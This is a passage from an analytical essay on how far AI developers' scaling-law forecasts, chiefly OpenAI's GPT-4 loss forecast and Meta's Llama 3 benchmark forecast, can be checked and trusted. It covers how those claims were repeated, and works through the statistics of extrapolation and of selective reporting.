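Meta also wanted to forecast benchmark scores, but it said that scaling laws usually predict only loss and can be noisy because they are based on runs with small compute budgets. It therefore predicted scores in two steps, and demonstrated the method on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions.

In the first step, Meta measured each model's loss on a question as the normalised negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Meta then fitted a straight line relating this loss to training compute, using only the small models. In the second step, it used an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to relate the loss to accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly).

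Predicting loss as an intermediate step helps because accuracy barely changes while models are still close to guessing. A model that raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer from 5 to 15 percent has improved a great deal, but its accuracy does not rise if it still prefers a wrong answer. Loss shows the improvement much earlier.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the loss on correct answers falls by 0.10 for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 0.90 at 10^22 operations. The flagship's compute is 3,800 times greater, or about 3.6 tenfold steps, so the first step predicts a loss of 0.54. If the S-curve gives 42 percent accuracy at a loss of 0.90 and 97 percent at 0.54, the forecast is 97 percent, even though no small model scored above 42 percent.

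That second step would be unreliable with small models alone, because if they cover only the lower part of the S, many different curves fit them equally well but differ at the top. Meta therefore added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* likewise found that it helps to fit forecasts of benchmark error to models trained with more compute than those used to forecast loss. The paper's forecast of average error over 17 tasks extended to models with just over 20 times the compute.

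The Llama 2 models also make Meta's forecast a smaller extrapolation than it first appears. Meta described it as extrapolating over four orders of magnitude, and the first step does cover a factor of 3,800, or about 3.6 orders. But the flagship used only about 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. If Meta included that model in the fit, it had to extrapolate the link between loss and accuracy much less far. However, Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and mix of training text, and Meta had to assume that the same S-curve would fit both families.

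Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and wrote that it "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's final performance. It gave no figure for the error, so it was no more precise than OpenAI on this point. It presented the method as a way to forecast benchmarks in general but showed the result for only one. It did not publish a dated forecast either. In the caption to its plot, Meta wrote that the analysis makes a prediction possible before training begins, but did not say that it had recorded one then.

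By 2024, a leading model's score on ARC Challenge was also easy to predict. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 96.3 percent, and Meta reported 96.9 percent for the version of its flagship Llama 3 model further trained to follow instructions. Anyone who expected Llama 3 to be about as good as GPT-4 could have guessed a score in the mid-nineties without training any small models.

Near the top of an S-curve, even a poor loss forecast produces a good accuracy forecast. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the forecast accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at the flagship's level, but by 11 points halfway up the curve. Meta's result would have been stronger evidence if the flagship had been expected to score 60 percent.

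A deeper problem is that the probability of the correct answer doesn't determine whether a model gets the question right. Two models that both give the correct answer a probability of 20 percent have the same loss on it, but one may get the question right because it spreads the rest thinly over many other answers, while the other gets it wrong because it gives 30 percent to one wrong answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reviews later attempts at such forecasts, describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue for this reason that an accurate forecast must also track the probability of the wrong answers. Meta's method can still work when the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers move together, as they may have done on ARC Challenge, but a developer can't assume they will on a new benchmark.

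Meta used its forecasts to choose training data. It trained small models on several candidate mixes of text and used them to predict how a large model would perform on each. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mix and tested it on several benchmarks. Because Meta relied on these predictions in spending its training budget, it had good reason to want them to be right. This makes it more believable that the method worked reasonably well inside the company.

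### What the release of the weights adds

Meta also released Llama 3's weights, the trained values of its parameters, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4. Anyone with enough hardware can run the flagship Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge to check its score, or measure its loss on any text.

The weights contain no record of what Meta predicted or when. To refit the forecast, an outsider would need the compute and loss of each small run, but Meta's release consisted of finished models. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses these instead, treating eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, as a natural experiment in scaling. They are poor substitutes for the missing runs because Meta trained the smaller ones on far more text than was optimal for their compute, then used the flagship model to improve them. A curve drawn through them is informative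 about the Llama family but doesn't reproduce the one Meta used.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that OpenAI released measured losses for 13 of its models in November 2026. The table below leaves out these losses because it covers only claims about prediction, and measurements of finished models can't show what OpenAI had predicted for them.

| Claim | Error as a number | Plot | Small-run results | Public forecast dated before the result | Weights |
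|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss (2023) | No | Yes | Points on the plot | No | No |
| GPT-4, programming test (2023) | No | One of six groups of problems | Points on the plot | No, though OpenAI wrote that it "registered" one | No |
| Llama 3, science questions (2024) | No | One benchmark | Points on plots, with the range of compute and model sizes | No | Yes |
| Altman, scaling laws in general (2025) | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |
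| OpenAI staff, GPT-4.5 and test loss (2025) | No | No | No | No | No |

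## How the claims were received and repeated

### Bowman's reading

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, presented OpenAI's loss forecast to readers outside the field as an established result. He reprinted the plot and called such precise prediction unusual in the history of software and even in modern AI research.

Bowman wrote that the small models "collectively took about 0.1%" of the resources that GPT-4 needed. He may be right, but readers can't derive that figure from OpenAI's report, which gave only an upper limit for each model (a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute for the loss forecast) and no total. If the largest small run was at that limit and each run used ten times the compute of the next smaller one, the whole set would have used about 0.011 percent of GPT-4's compute, a ninth of Bowman's figure. Ten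 runs at the limit would have used exactly 0.1 percent, and any failed or unpublished runs would add to the total.

He was more careful about what the forecast covered. He said that scaling laws generally predict only loss, so a developer who trains a larger model is buying a "mystery box". The model will probably have valuable new abilities, but the developer can't predict which. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Researchers apparently discovered only after training it that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. Several months after its wide release, they found that it did better on hard problems if it wrote out its reasoning. The survey's first heading, that language models "predictably get more capable with increasing investment", doesn't mention that specific abilities are hard to predict.

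Bowman took his evidence from earlier publications, so his endorsement adds no new measurement. It still has some value because he was in a good position to notice if OpenAI's loss forecast was out of line with what other developers could do. Anthropic trains models of the same kind, and Bowman wrote that his claims reflected views fairly widely shared among the people who build them.

Specialists were less ready to treat the prediction of abilities as a solved problem. OpenAI called its programming predictions "very accurate" in March 2023. Seven months later, the research paper *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* cited OpenAI for the view that predictable scaling was still a "very challenging and aspirational goal", and presented its own work as an initial attempt. For tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, the researchers had fitted curves to results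 they already had but had not yet predicted new ones, and they had not tried models of 10 billion parameters or more.

### How the wording grew

In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presented the arguments about further scaling as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites the GPT-4 report as proof that OpenAI could predict "the performance of the final GPT-4 model" from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI had used models that small to predict only GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code. The Believer then argues that a trend that has held for eight orders of magnitude should hold for the next eight, and that the resulting models could probably speed up AI research.

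Even if the GPT-4 forecast had been perfect, it would be weak evidence for that step, because it covered one model and extended four orders of magnitude beyond the small runs. Scaling much further would also require more text than developers may have. Patel's Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than is available, unless developers find a substitute. The Believer says that loss has been "precise down to many decimal places" over millionfold increases in compute, but OpenAI's report gave no numerical error.

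Patel was less certain than his Believer. He gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the Skeptic was right. He also warned that he was probably missing crucial evidence because the laboratories were publishing so little research. When so little is published, much of the argument can end up depending on a sentence from a company's report.

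The account that departed furthest from OpenAI's wording was Conor Bronsdon's *What GPT-4 Technical Report Teaches About Building Safe AI Systems*, published on the website of Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Bronsdon wrote that "independent validation" had confirmed predictions of performance on specialized tasks, including coding tests, from models with 10,000 times less compute. He named no validator, and OpenAI's report describes no outside check of its forecasts for loss or for the programming test. He also gave the wrong factor for coding, since OpenAI claimed 10,000 for the loss forecast but only 1,000 for the programming test.

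Bronsdon may have been thinking of the exams, which did involve outside testers. Stanford CRFM gave GPT-4 a point for third-party evaluation because contractors had tested it on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, and because CaseText and Stanford CodeX had tested it on the bar exam. Those tests measured the finished model and did not check the forecasts. Carelessness is at least as likely an explanation, since Bronsdon's page puts GPT-4's HumanEval score above 85 percent, while OpenAI reported 67.0 percent.

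| Text | Compute of the small models | What they predicted | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's for each model | Final loss on OpenAI's internal code | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, programming | At most 1/1,000 for each model | Pass rates on part of HumanEval | OpenAI |
| Bowman | About 0.1 percent in total | "A key overall measure" of performance | OpenAI |
| Patel's Believer | 10,000 times less | The performance of the final model | OpenAI |
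| Bronsdon | 10,000 times less | Performance on specialized tasks, including coding | "Independent validation" |

Most of these changes look innocent. "Loss" means little to general readers, so writers replace it with "performance", which readers take to mean ability. OpenAI's abstract contributed to this by using "performance" for both forecasts.

### The complaint about secrecy

Researchers criticized OpenAI's secrecy as soon as the GPT-4 report came out. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected several reactions. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source tools for machine learning, found it hard as a scientist to rely on results she could not "verify or replicate". Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called GPT-4 a product, not science. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought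 it misleading to call the document a technical report when it had no technical details.

None of the researchers whom Vice quotes mentioned the scaling section. Kambhampati's complaint is a little unfair to that section, because it is one of the few places where OpenAI printed formulas and explained a method. Luccioni's complaint applies more strongly to the loss forecast than to most of the report, because outsiders with access to GPT-4 could run a public benchmark and compare the scores, but they could not measure its loss on OpenAI's private code.

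The scientist and AI skeptic Gary Marcus accused OpenAI and Microsoft of making "unreviewed and unreviewable claims". He could accept a company keeping secrets, as Coca-Cola does with its formula, but he objected to companies presenting secret work with graphs, tables and abstracts, as if others had vetted it. This fairly describes the loss plot, although Marcus did not discuss it and was mainly attacking Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 was an early form of artificial general intelligence. In an earlier piece, which Communications of the ACM republished, he had called GPT-4 "a step backwards for science". He wrote that outsiders did not know its size or training data, so they could not explain its successes or predict its failures. He did not mention OpenAI's claim that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results.

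Stanford CRFM's transparency index of May 2024 quantified the secrecy that critics had complained about. GPT-4 scored zero for compute and data size, as Luccioni and Marcus would have expected, but it earned one point for reporting rigorous evaluations of its capabilities and another because outsiders could reproduce them, mostly by running public benchmarks. The index has no item for forecasts under either compute or capabilities. OpenAI's loss forecast would probably have failed the reproducibility test, which requires public data or a description good enough for others to build a reasonable substitute. Under the compute item, developers are also expected to make clear whether their figure covers a single run or additional ones, which would have settled the question about Bowman's 0.1 percent.

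### The complaint about loss

Another complaint is that even accurate predictions of loss reveal little about what a model can do. Patel's Skeptic points out that models already beat people at predicting the next token, so further gains need not bring general intelligence. The Believer replies that benchmark scores also rise with scale. The Skeptic has looked at some of the benchmark questions and thinks they mostly test memory, such as one about who was president when Bill Clinton was born.

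In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They cite OpenAI's plot, without questioning it, as a sign that earlier trends in loss had continued. They consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable, because loss might stop falling, but uninteresting unless lower loss brings greater ability. They think the strong hypothesis would matter a great deal but can't be tested while its supporters decline to say which abilities will appear and when. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want exact predictions before a model is scaled up, ideally pre-registered and on a varied set of measures.

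A loss forecast can reveal a fault in an expensive training run, so "uninteresting" is too harsh from a developer's point of view. OpenAI's loss forecast shows that a claim can be falsifiable without being auditable.

The complaints about secrecy and about loss need different remedies. If OpenAI published the compute and loss of every small run, Luccioni could check the curve, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would still want to know what the curve implied about ability. A dated, accurate forecast of a model's score on a new mathematics exam would do much to satisfy them, even if OpenAI kept its method secret. OpenAI's undated programming forecast was a modest attempt at this kind of prediction.

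### Official reports

Official reports have made little use of OpenAI's claim. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, bases its account of scaling laws on the papers by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups and takes its plot of loss against compute from Hoffmann's. It cites the GPT-4 report for exam scores. The paper concludes that rapid progress is likely to continue for several years, partly because of scaling laws and partly because of trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. None of the evidence it cites for this conclusion depends on OpenAI's forecast. It adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model will gain.

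*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, also separates loss from ability. It describes scaling laws as reliable for predicting loss, but loss as an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks. It therefore concludes that better ways of predicting capabilities are worth funding, because they would help governments aim their interventions at the right models.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly supports scaling laws with empirical studies, and includes a plot from one of them that shows many training runs of different sizes. It warns that there is "no mathematical guarantee" that the laws will hold beyond the range of the data, and treats the prediction of specific new capabilities as an open question. It also quotes Anthropic's research principles, which say that the company develops scaling laws to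 train networks "more efficiently and predictably", but it uses the quotation to show how some laboratories think about compute, not as proof that their forecasts succeed.

The series continued with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2026 edition describes scaling laws more broadly than the interim report did, and its passage on them does not mention the GPT-4 forecast. It says that performance tends to improve by a predictable amount with every tenfold increase in compute, on tasks that include image recognition and code generation, and that this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, up to today's frontier systems. Many of those systems are closed, so outsiders must rely on estimates or the developer's word to plot their performance against compute.

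The 2026 report notes that many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investments. It warns that the laws may stop holding and that they predict technical measures, not economic value. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though, according to the report, its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. That consistency is hard to check because OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4.5's loss when it released the model.

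### Forecasters

Forecasters outside the AI companies used the claim more directly. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's own attempt to predict the model from public information. The method assumed that loss would follow a power law, that benchmark scores would rise linearly as loss fell, and that GPT-4 contained no major algorithmic advance. The retrospective describes the predictions of loss and of some capabilities as fairly accurate, and cites OpenAI's report as a similar case.

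Readers can check the predictions of benchmark scores against the scores OpenAI published, but they can't check the prediction of loss, because the only loss in OpenAI's report was for private code. The outside forecast and OpenAI's can therefore broadly agree without either confirming the other.

Other outsiders did worse. Bowman describes a competition in the summer of 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tests over the next four years. Within one year, the actual scores were well above the consensus forecast for 2024. By early 2023, GPT-4 had beaten the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI reported a score. If developers could have predicted such scores from small models, publishing the predictions beforehand would have helped everyone else.

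### Whether to take a developer's word

There are good reasons to believe OpenAI. The UK government's discussion paper cites a remark by the company's chief executive that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and a company about to spend that much has a strong incentive to forecast well. A false claim would also have been risky. Sutskever said, in an interview that Vice quotes, that GPT-4 took "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time", so many people could have known if the forecast had failed.

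The loss forecast also fits the smooth trends in loss that Kaplan's group had published three years earlier, and a claim that agrees with earlier results needs less evidence than one that contradicts them. OpenAI also disclosed that its forecast missed on the easiest programming problems, which a company trying to deceive readers could easily have left out.

But seeming predictable also has commercial value. Bowman called scaling laws "a powerful tool for driving investment" because they let a team propose a project costing many millions with reasonable confidence that it will pay off. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) says AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their models and in future progress, and judges this "highly likely to influence the public and private statements" of industry figures. It also notes that developers often publish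 their model reports without external review.

OpenAI's financial interest weakens some of the reasons to trust the claim, though it does not make the claim false. The money at stake gave the company a reason to make accurate forecasts for its own use, but no reason to disclose the ones that failed. If OpenAI left out a failed forecast or an inconvenient run, every sentence in its report could still be true, and its staff would have had no false statement to expose.

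The silence of staff is also weak evidence when they aren't free to speak. Patel found that researchers at the big laboratories were confident about their next methods but would not give him details, citing confidentiality. The Annex describes the resulting imbalance, in which people inside the companies may know more about the next generation of models and outsiders will still find it hard to monitor what is coming.

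There is therefore most reason to trust the narrowest version of the claim, that a curve fitted to small models came close to GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code. It is reasonable to believe this on the company's word, but not to put a number on "close". The programming forecast deserves less confidence. OpenAI had the same incentives and staff for both predictions, but in 2023 there was much less published evidence that scores on particular tasks could be predicted than that loss could be.

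## What an accurate prediction would show

Suppose OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss as it says it did, by fitting a curve to small models alone and using no partial results from the large run, and that the actual loss was close to the curve. How much an outsider can conclude from this match depends on how easily a poor method could have produced it.

### Beating crude forecasts

In the invented example used to explain the method, the true curve has a floor of 1.0. The three pilot models use 10^-8, 10^-6 and 10^-4 of the large run's compute, and the large run ends at a loss of 1.20 nats per token.

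A forecaster with no theory might repeat the loss of the largest pilot, 1.50. Another might draw a power law without a floor through the pilots at 10^-8 and 10^-4. Loss falls by about a third between those two, from 2.26 to 1.50, and the same proportional fall over the next ten-thousandfold increase in compute would give about 1.00. A straight line through the same two pilots, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would give 0.74. These forecasts miss the final loss of 1.20 by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.46, so a method that came within 0.02 would have done far better.

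A miss of 0.20 would probably have been visible even on OpenAI's plot, so the match is evidence that its method was better than these. But these are weak alternatives. Henighan's group had been fitting curves with a floor since 2020, and a knowledgeable rival could have made a reasonable guess by taking a typical exponent from published work and measuring one or two small models on the same code. OpenAI did not compare its forecast with any other, so readers can't tell how much its series of small runs improved the forecast.

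### The sensitivity to the floor

A more serious alternative is a curve of the same form with a slightly different floor. Suppose a second developer has the same pilots but believes the floor is 0.9 instead of 1.0, and refits the curve through the two outer pilots. The exponent changes from -0.100 to -0.089. At the middle pilot the two curves differ by only 0.01, but the forecast for the large run drops to 1.17. The table shows the same calculation for other floors, using the same two outer pilots.

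| Assumed floor | Loss at 10^-6 | Forecast at full compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 (true) | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 1.78 | 1.24 |

If the pilot losses are uncertain by about 0.01, the developer can't tell which of the last three rows is right. OpenAI's phrase "high accuracy" doesn't identify the right row either, because it could describe a miss of 0.03 or 0.003.

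A difference of 0.03 matters because it can correspond to several times the compute. A developer who trusted the curve with a floor of 0.9 and then measured 1.20 might spend weeks looking for a fault that did not exist.

Researchers run into this problem with real models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) made several independent estimates of a scaling law, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. They also compared two network designs that differ in where they place a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The design that was behind seemed likely to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own fitted floor, but not if both shared one. The forecast of which design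 would be better at large scale therefore depended on an assumption about the floor that the small models could not settle.

### How errors in the small runs grow

The same paper gives a formula for how an error in one pilot affects the forecast. It is exact only if the forecaster already knows the floor. The logarithm of the remaining loss, the part above the floor, then falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the pilots' values on that scale. The weight on pilot j, called its leverage, is

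h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here K is the number of pilots, u_j is the logarithm of pilot j's compute, ū is the average of those logarithms, and u* is the logarithm of the large run's compute. S is the sum of the squared differences between each u_j and ū.

In the invented example, the pilots' logarithms are -8, -6 and -4, the average is -6, S is 8, and u* is 0. The leverages are -1.17 for the smallest pilot, 0.33 for the middle one and 1.83 for the largest. If the developer overestimates the part above the floor by 1 percent at the largest pilot, the forecast of that part will be about 1.83 percent too high. The same mistake at the smallest pilot makes the curve too steep, so the forecast is too low.

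Leverage also grows with the extrapolation factor. If the target run were only 100 times the size of the largest pilot, that pilot's leverage would be 1.33, and every further hundredfold increase adds 0.5. Zhao and Ren illustrate the same pattern with synthetic pilot runs. The 90 percent band around their forecast widens steadily with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. Their band assumes a fixed floor, and they point out that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty.

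The next table shows roughly how much it adds. In each row, the developer records one pilot's loss 0.01 too high and the other two exactly.

| Pilot with the error | Change in forecast, floor known | Change in forecast, floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | -0.002 | +0.009 |
| 10^-6 | +0.001 | -0.035 |
| 10^-4 | +0.007 | +0.034 |

These errors hardly matter when the floor is known. Leverage magnifies them relative to the part of the loss above the floor, but that part is much smaller at the large run. Developers who forecast loss on text, however, have to fit the floor. An error in the largest pilot then more than triples, and the middle pilot, which has almost no influence when the floor is known, becomes just as important.

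The error also grows as the prediction extends further beyond the pilots. When the floor is fitted, a mistake of 0.01 at the largest pilot becomes 0.022 at 100 times its compute, 0.034 at 10,000 times and 0.043 at a million times. It levels off at about 0.07, which is the error in the floor. A real developer would have more than three pilots, which would average out some of the noise.

Running more pilots doesn't correct an error they all share, such as poor tuning. An incomplete search for the best training settings can leave a model's loss too high but never too low. Small models are affected most. At 4 million parameters, Lourie's group found that 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With only 4 settings tried at each size, the researchers could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was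 clear but extrapolated poorly, and it took 256 to make it accurate. In their analysis, the gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to M^(-2/γ), where M is the number of settings tried and γ is the number of independent ways in which the settings matter. If γ is 2, halving the gap takes twice as many runs.

In her survey *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, treats fitting as a tricky problem in its own right. The survey includes a simulation of these effects in which readers can change the precision of the loss figures, the noise and the range of the pilots. According to *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, small changes to these settings produce completely different curves and forecasts of the resources needed. Weng's real example is the fit that Hoffmann's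 group published for Chinchilla. The fitting program averaged the losses instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that it stopped too early, and rounding to two significant digits added further error.

Because the forecast is this fragile, a close match would count in OpenAI's favour. A forecast based on badly tuned pilot runs or a careless fit would be unlikely to land within 0.01 of the result after extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. A miss of 0.05 would be much less impressive.

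### What an announced success is worth

Readers usually hear about a forecast only if the developer chooses to publish it. Suppose a good forecasting method succeeds 95 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, and a developer makes one forecast and announces it only if it succeeds. An announcement is then only 1.9 times as likely if the method is good as if it is poor. A reader who started with even odds should now think there is a 66 percent chance that the method is good.

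Unreported attempts weaken the evidence further. If the developer made three independent forecasts and would announce any success, a good method would almost always produce at least one, but a poor method would produce one 87.5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.14 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

A public list of every forecast, recorded before the results, would be much more informative because readers could count the failures. Each success still multiplies the odds that the method is good by 1.9, but each failure divides them by 10, since a good method fails 5 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent. Ten successes out of ten would favour the good method by about 600 to 1, nine by 32 to 1, and eight by less than 2 to 1. Without a list, readers cannot tell whether a developer's five announced successes were its only forecasts, which would favour the good method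 by 25 to 1, or five out of ten, which would count against it by about 4,000 to 1.

These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. Forecasts made by the same team with the same fitting program tend to succeed or fail together, so a real list would be weaker evidence.

The 50 percent also depends on what counts as success. If a forecast had to come within 0.01, the poor method might succeed only 5 percent of the time and the good one 80 percent. A single announced success would then favour the good method by 16 to 1. A developer that publishes the size of its error lets readers apply a strict standard like this.

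Developers can also be selective within a single forecast. Li and colleagues point out that researchers use different equations, training setups and fitting procedures, and that each choice can change the resulting law. A developer who tries several combinations after seeing the result has several chances to find one that matches it. Lourie's group guarded against this by testing its curve on models it had not used to decide how to fit the curve. It left out the two shortest training lengths because this improved predictions for models of 67 and 134 million parameters, and then tested the curve on models of 268 million parameters.

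If OpenAI's account is true, the company made its prediction shortly after training began, so it could not have adjusted its loss curve in this way. It could still have chosen afterwards which forecasts to publish, just as it may have chosen which group of HumanEval problems to plot. But it also commented on its forecasts for the other five groups, including one that failed.

### Whether the training software worked

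OpenAI wrote that it forecast the loss to "verify the scalability of our optimization infrastructure". The match between the forecast and the final loss supports this modest conclusion well, since faults in training tend to raise the loss. Lourie and colleagues similarly treat a scaling law's failure to appear as a sign of a problem with the settings, the model or the code.

The conclusion still depends on assumptions beyond the match. One is that the forecast was correct, because a fault that raised the loss by 0.03 would go unnoticed if the forecast was 0.03 too high. Another is that the small runs did not share the fault. If a program silently dropped every tenth document in runs of every size, the whole curve would shift and the forecast would still match. The fault must also affect loss on the text that OpenAI measured, which was its own code, so a problem confined to Japanese prose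 might not have shown up.

OpenAI could check most of this from its own logs and knew the size of the error, so the match between prediction and result was probably more useful to the company than it can be to anyone else.

### Whether the recipe followed a smooth curve

An outsider could draw the broader conclusion that OpenAI's recipe followed one smooth curve from the smallest model to GPT-4, but only by assuming that OpenAI plotted every relevant run and used the same recipe for all of them. The prediction error must also have been small compared with the gap between competing curves. In the invented example, the outsider would need to know whether the large run ended at 1.20 or 1.17.

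Even if GPT-4's loss matched the prediction, OpenAI had no measurements between the largest of its small models and GPT-4. Loss could have deviated from the predicted curve at a hundredth of GPT-4's compute and returned to it by GPT-4's scale. Earlier work on scaling makes this unlikely, but the match does not rule it out.

A smooth curve also doesn't prove that the recipe was good. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the parabola-fitting method Meta used to choose Llama 3's size gives biased answers about how to divide compute, even on synthetic data with no noise. Applied to Meta's published results, the bias implies a model with too few parameters, an error equivalent to 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. A developer that made the same slight misallocation at every size could still see its losses fall along a smooth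 curve, slightly higher than necessary, and could forecast the large run accurately.

### Whether the curve will continue

Investors and policymakers care most about models that nobody has trained yet. The curve extends to those models only if its exponent and floor stay the same beyond the largest model measured. Zhao and Ren explain that a power law usually describes only the middle stretch, between an early plateau, where the model does little better than its best simple guess, and a late one near the floor. A good fit in that stretch gives little indication of where the late plateau begins.

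The two invented curves also move further apart. After another ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the loss is 1.08 on the curve with a floor of 1.0 and 1.02 on the curve with a floor of 0.9. If the floor is really 1.0, reaching 1.02 would take about three million times more compute than the other curve predicts. Investors can therefore learn very little about the cost of reaching 1.02 from an accuracy claim too vague to separate 1.20 from 1.17.

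The recipe would also have to stay the same, which may be impossible if developers run short of new text. DeepTech深科技 describes two studies of repeated text that Weng reviews. In the 2023 study, the value of repeated text fell exponentially with each repetition. In the 2026 study, larger models were more sensitive to repetition. If a future run has to reuse much of its text, a curve fitted to models trained only on new text will probably predict too low a loss.

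At least one earlier trend changed outside the range where researchers first measured it. Kaplan's group studied small models, and Hoffmann's group later revised its advice on how to divide compute. In Weng's account, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, the original advice had been a reasonable local approximation for those small models. It did not concern loss itself, but it also came from a careful fit to regular data.

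### Whether abilities and dangers are predictable

The match in loss supports this conclusion least, because the conclusion is about abilities and needs a reliable link between loss and abilities. Lourie's group assumes, based on earlier experiments by other researchers, that models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. The link does not hold if the data changes.

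The link between loss and ability is less helpful for a frontier model. For other models, a developer can find an existing model that was trained on the same data and reached the forecast loss, and expect similar abilities. But a run like GPT-4's is meant to reach a lower loss than any earlier model, so there is no existing model to compare it with. The developer also has to extrapolate the relationship between loss and ability, which, according to Lourie's group, is not always predictable and may even change direction.

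Direct forecasts of task scores have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the pattern. If each task had a 39 percent chance of scaling predictably, a developer who tried six unrelated tasks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did, so a single published success is weak evidence about the other tasks.

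An outsider would need to assume even more to draw conclusions about a model's dangers. They would have to assume that the forecast covers harmful abilities the small models lack entirely, and that it still holds after later training and when real people use the model. Even a perfect prediction of loss doesn't establish either assumption.

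## Tests on models that anyone can inspect

Researchers can test forecasts like OpenAI's on models whose compute, training text and results are public. In a backtest, they set aside the results of a finished large run, predict them from smaller runs and measure the error. Some open developers also publish forecasts before a large run ends. These tests can't show what OpenAI did in 2022, but they give an idea of how hard such forecasts are and how far they can extrapolate.

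### Backtests of loss

A scaling law can fit past training runs closely and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) showed this with the runs behind the Chinchilla scaling law. That law adds a constant, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the amount of training text grows, with five adjustable numbers in all. When Li and Maddison fitted it to all the runs, it described them well, including those that used the most compute. They then fitted it only to runs that used less compute, so that the largest run it had to predict used fifty times as much as any run in the fit. The forecasts were noticeably worse, and they deteriorated further as this gap widened.

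The backtest extrapolated by a factor of 50, far less than the 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast, but OpenAI had an easier problem. The Chinchilla formula had to predict losses for many combinations of model size and amount of text at each budget, including models that were too large or too small for their text. OpenAI had to predict only one loss, for a model trained by the same methods as its pilots, and its formula had only three constants. The backtest is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's claim, but much stronger evidence against assuming that a curve that fits the small models well will also predict the large one.

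Li and Maddison also proposed a formula based on a simplified model of the training process. It splits the loss into the floor and three errors, which come from having too few parameters, stopping training too soon, and learning on small, noisy batches of text. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used in the fit, and it predicted losses better than the Chinchilla formula did. That is encouraging for long-range forecasts, but the largest budget in the experiment was 6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/350,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

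### Loss forecasts made in public

The closest open counterpart to OpenAI's loss forecast comes from Marin, which trains language models in public and shares its code, data recipes and training logs. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. All of Marin's full-time engineers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena, according to its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

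In 2026 Marin released Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe on compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a pre-registered forecast came within 0.2 percent of the largest run's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that run. The run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens.

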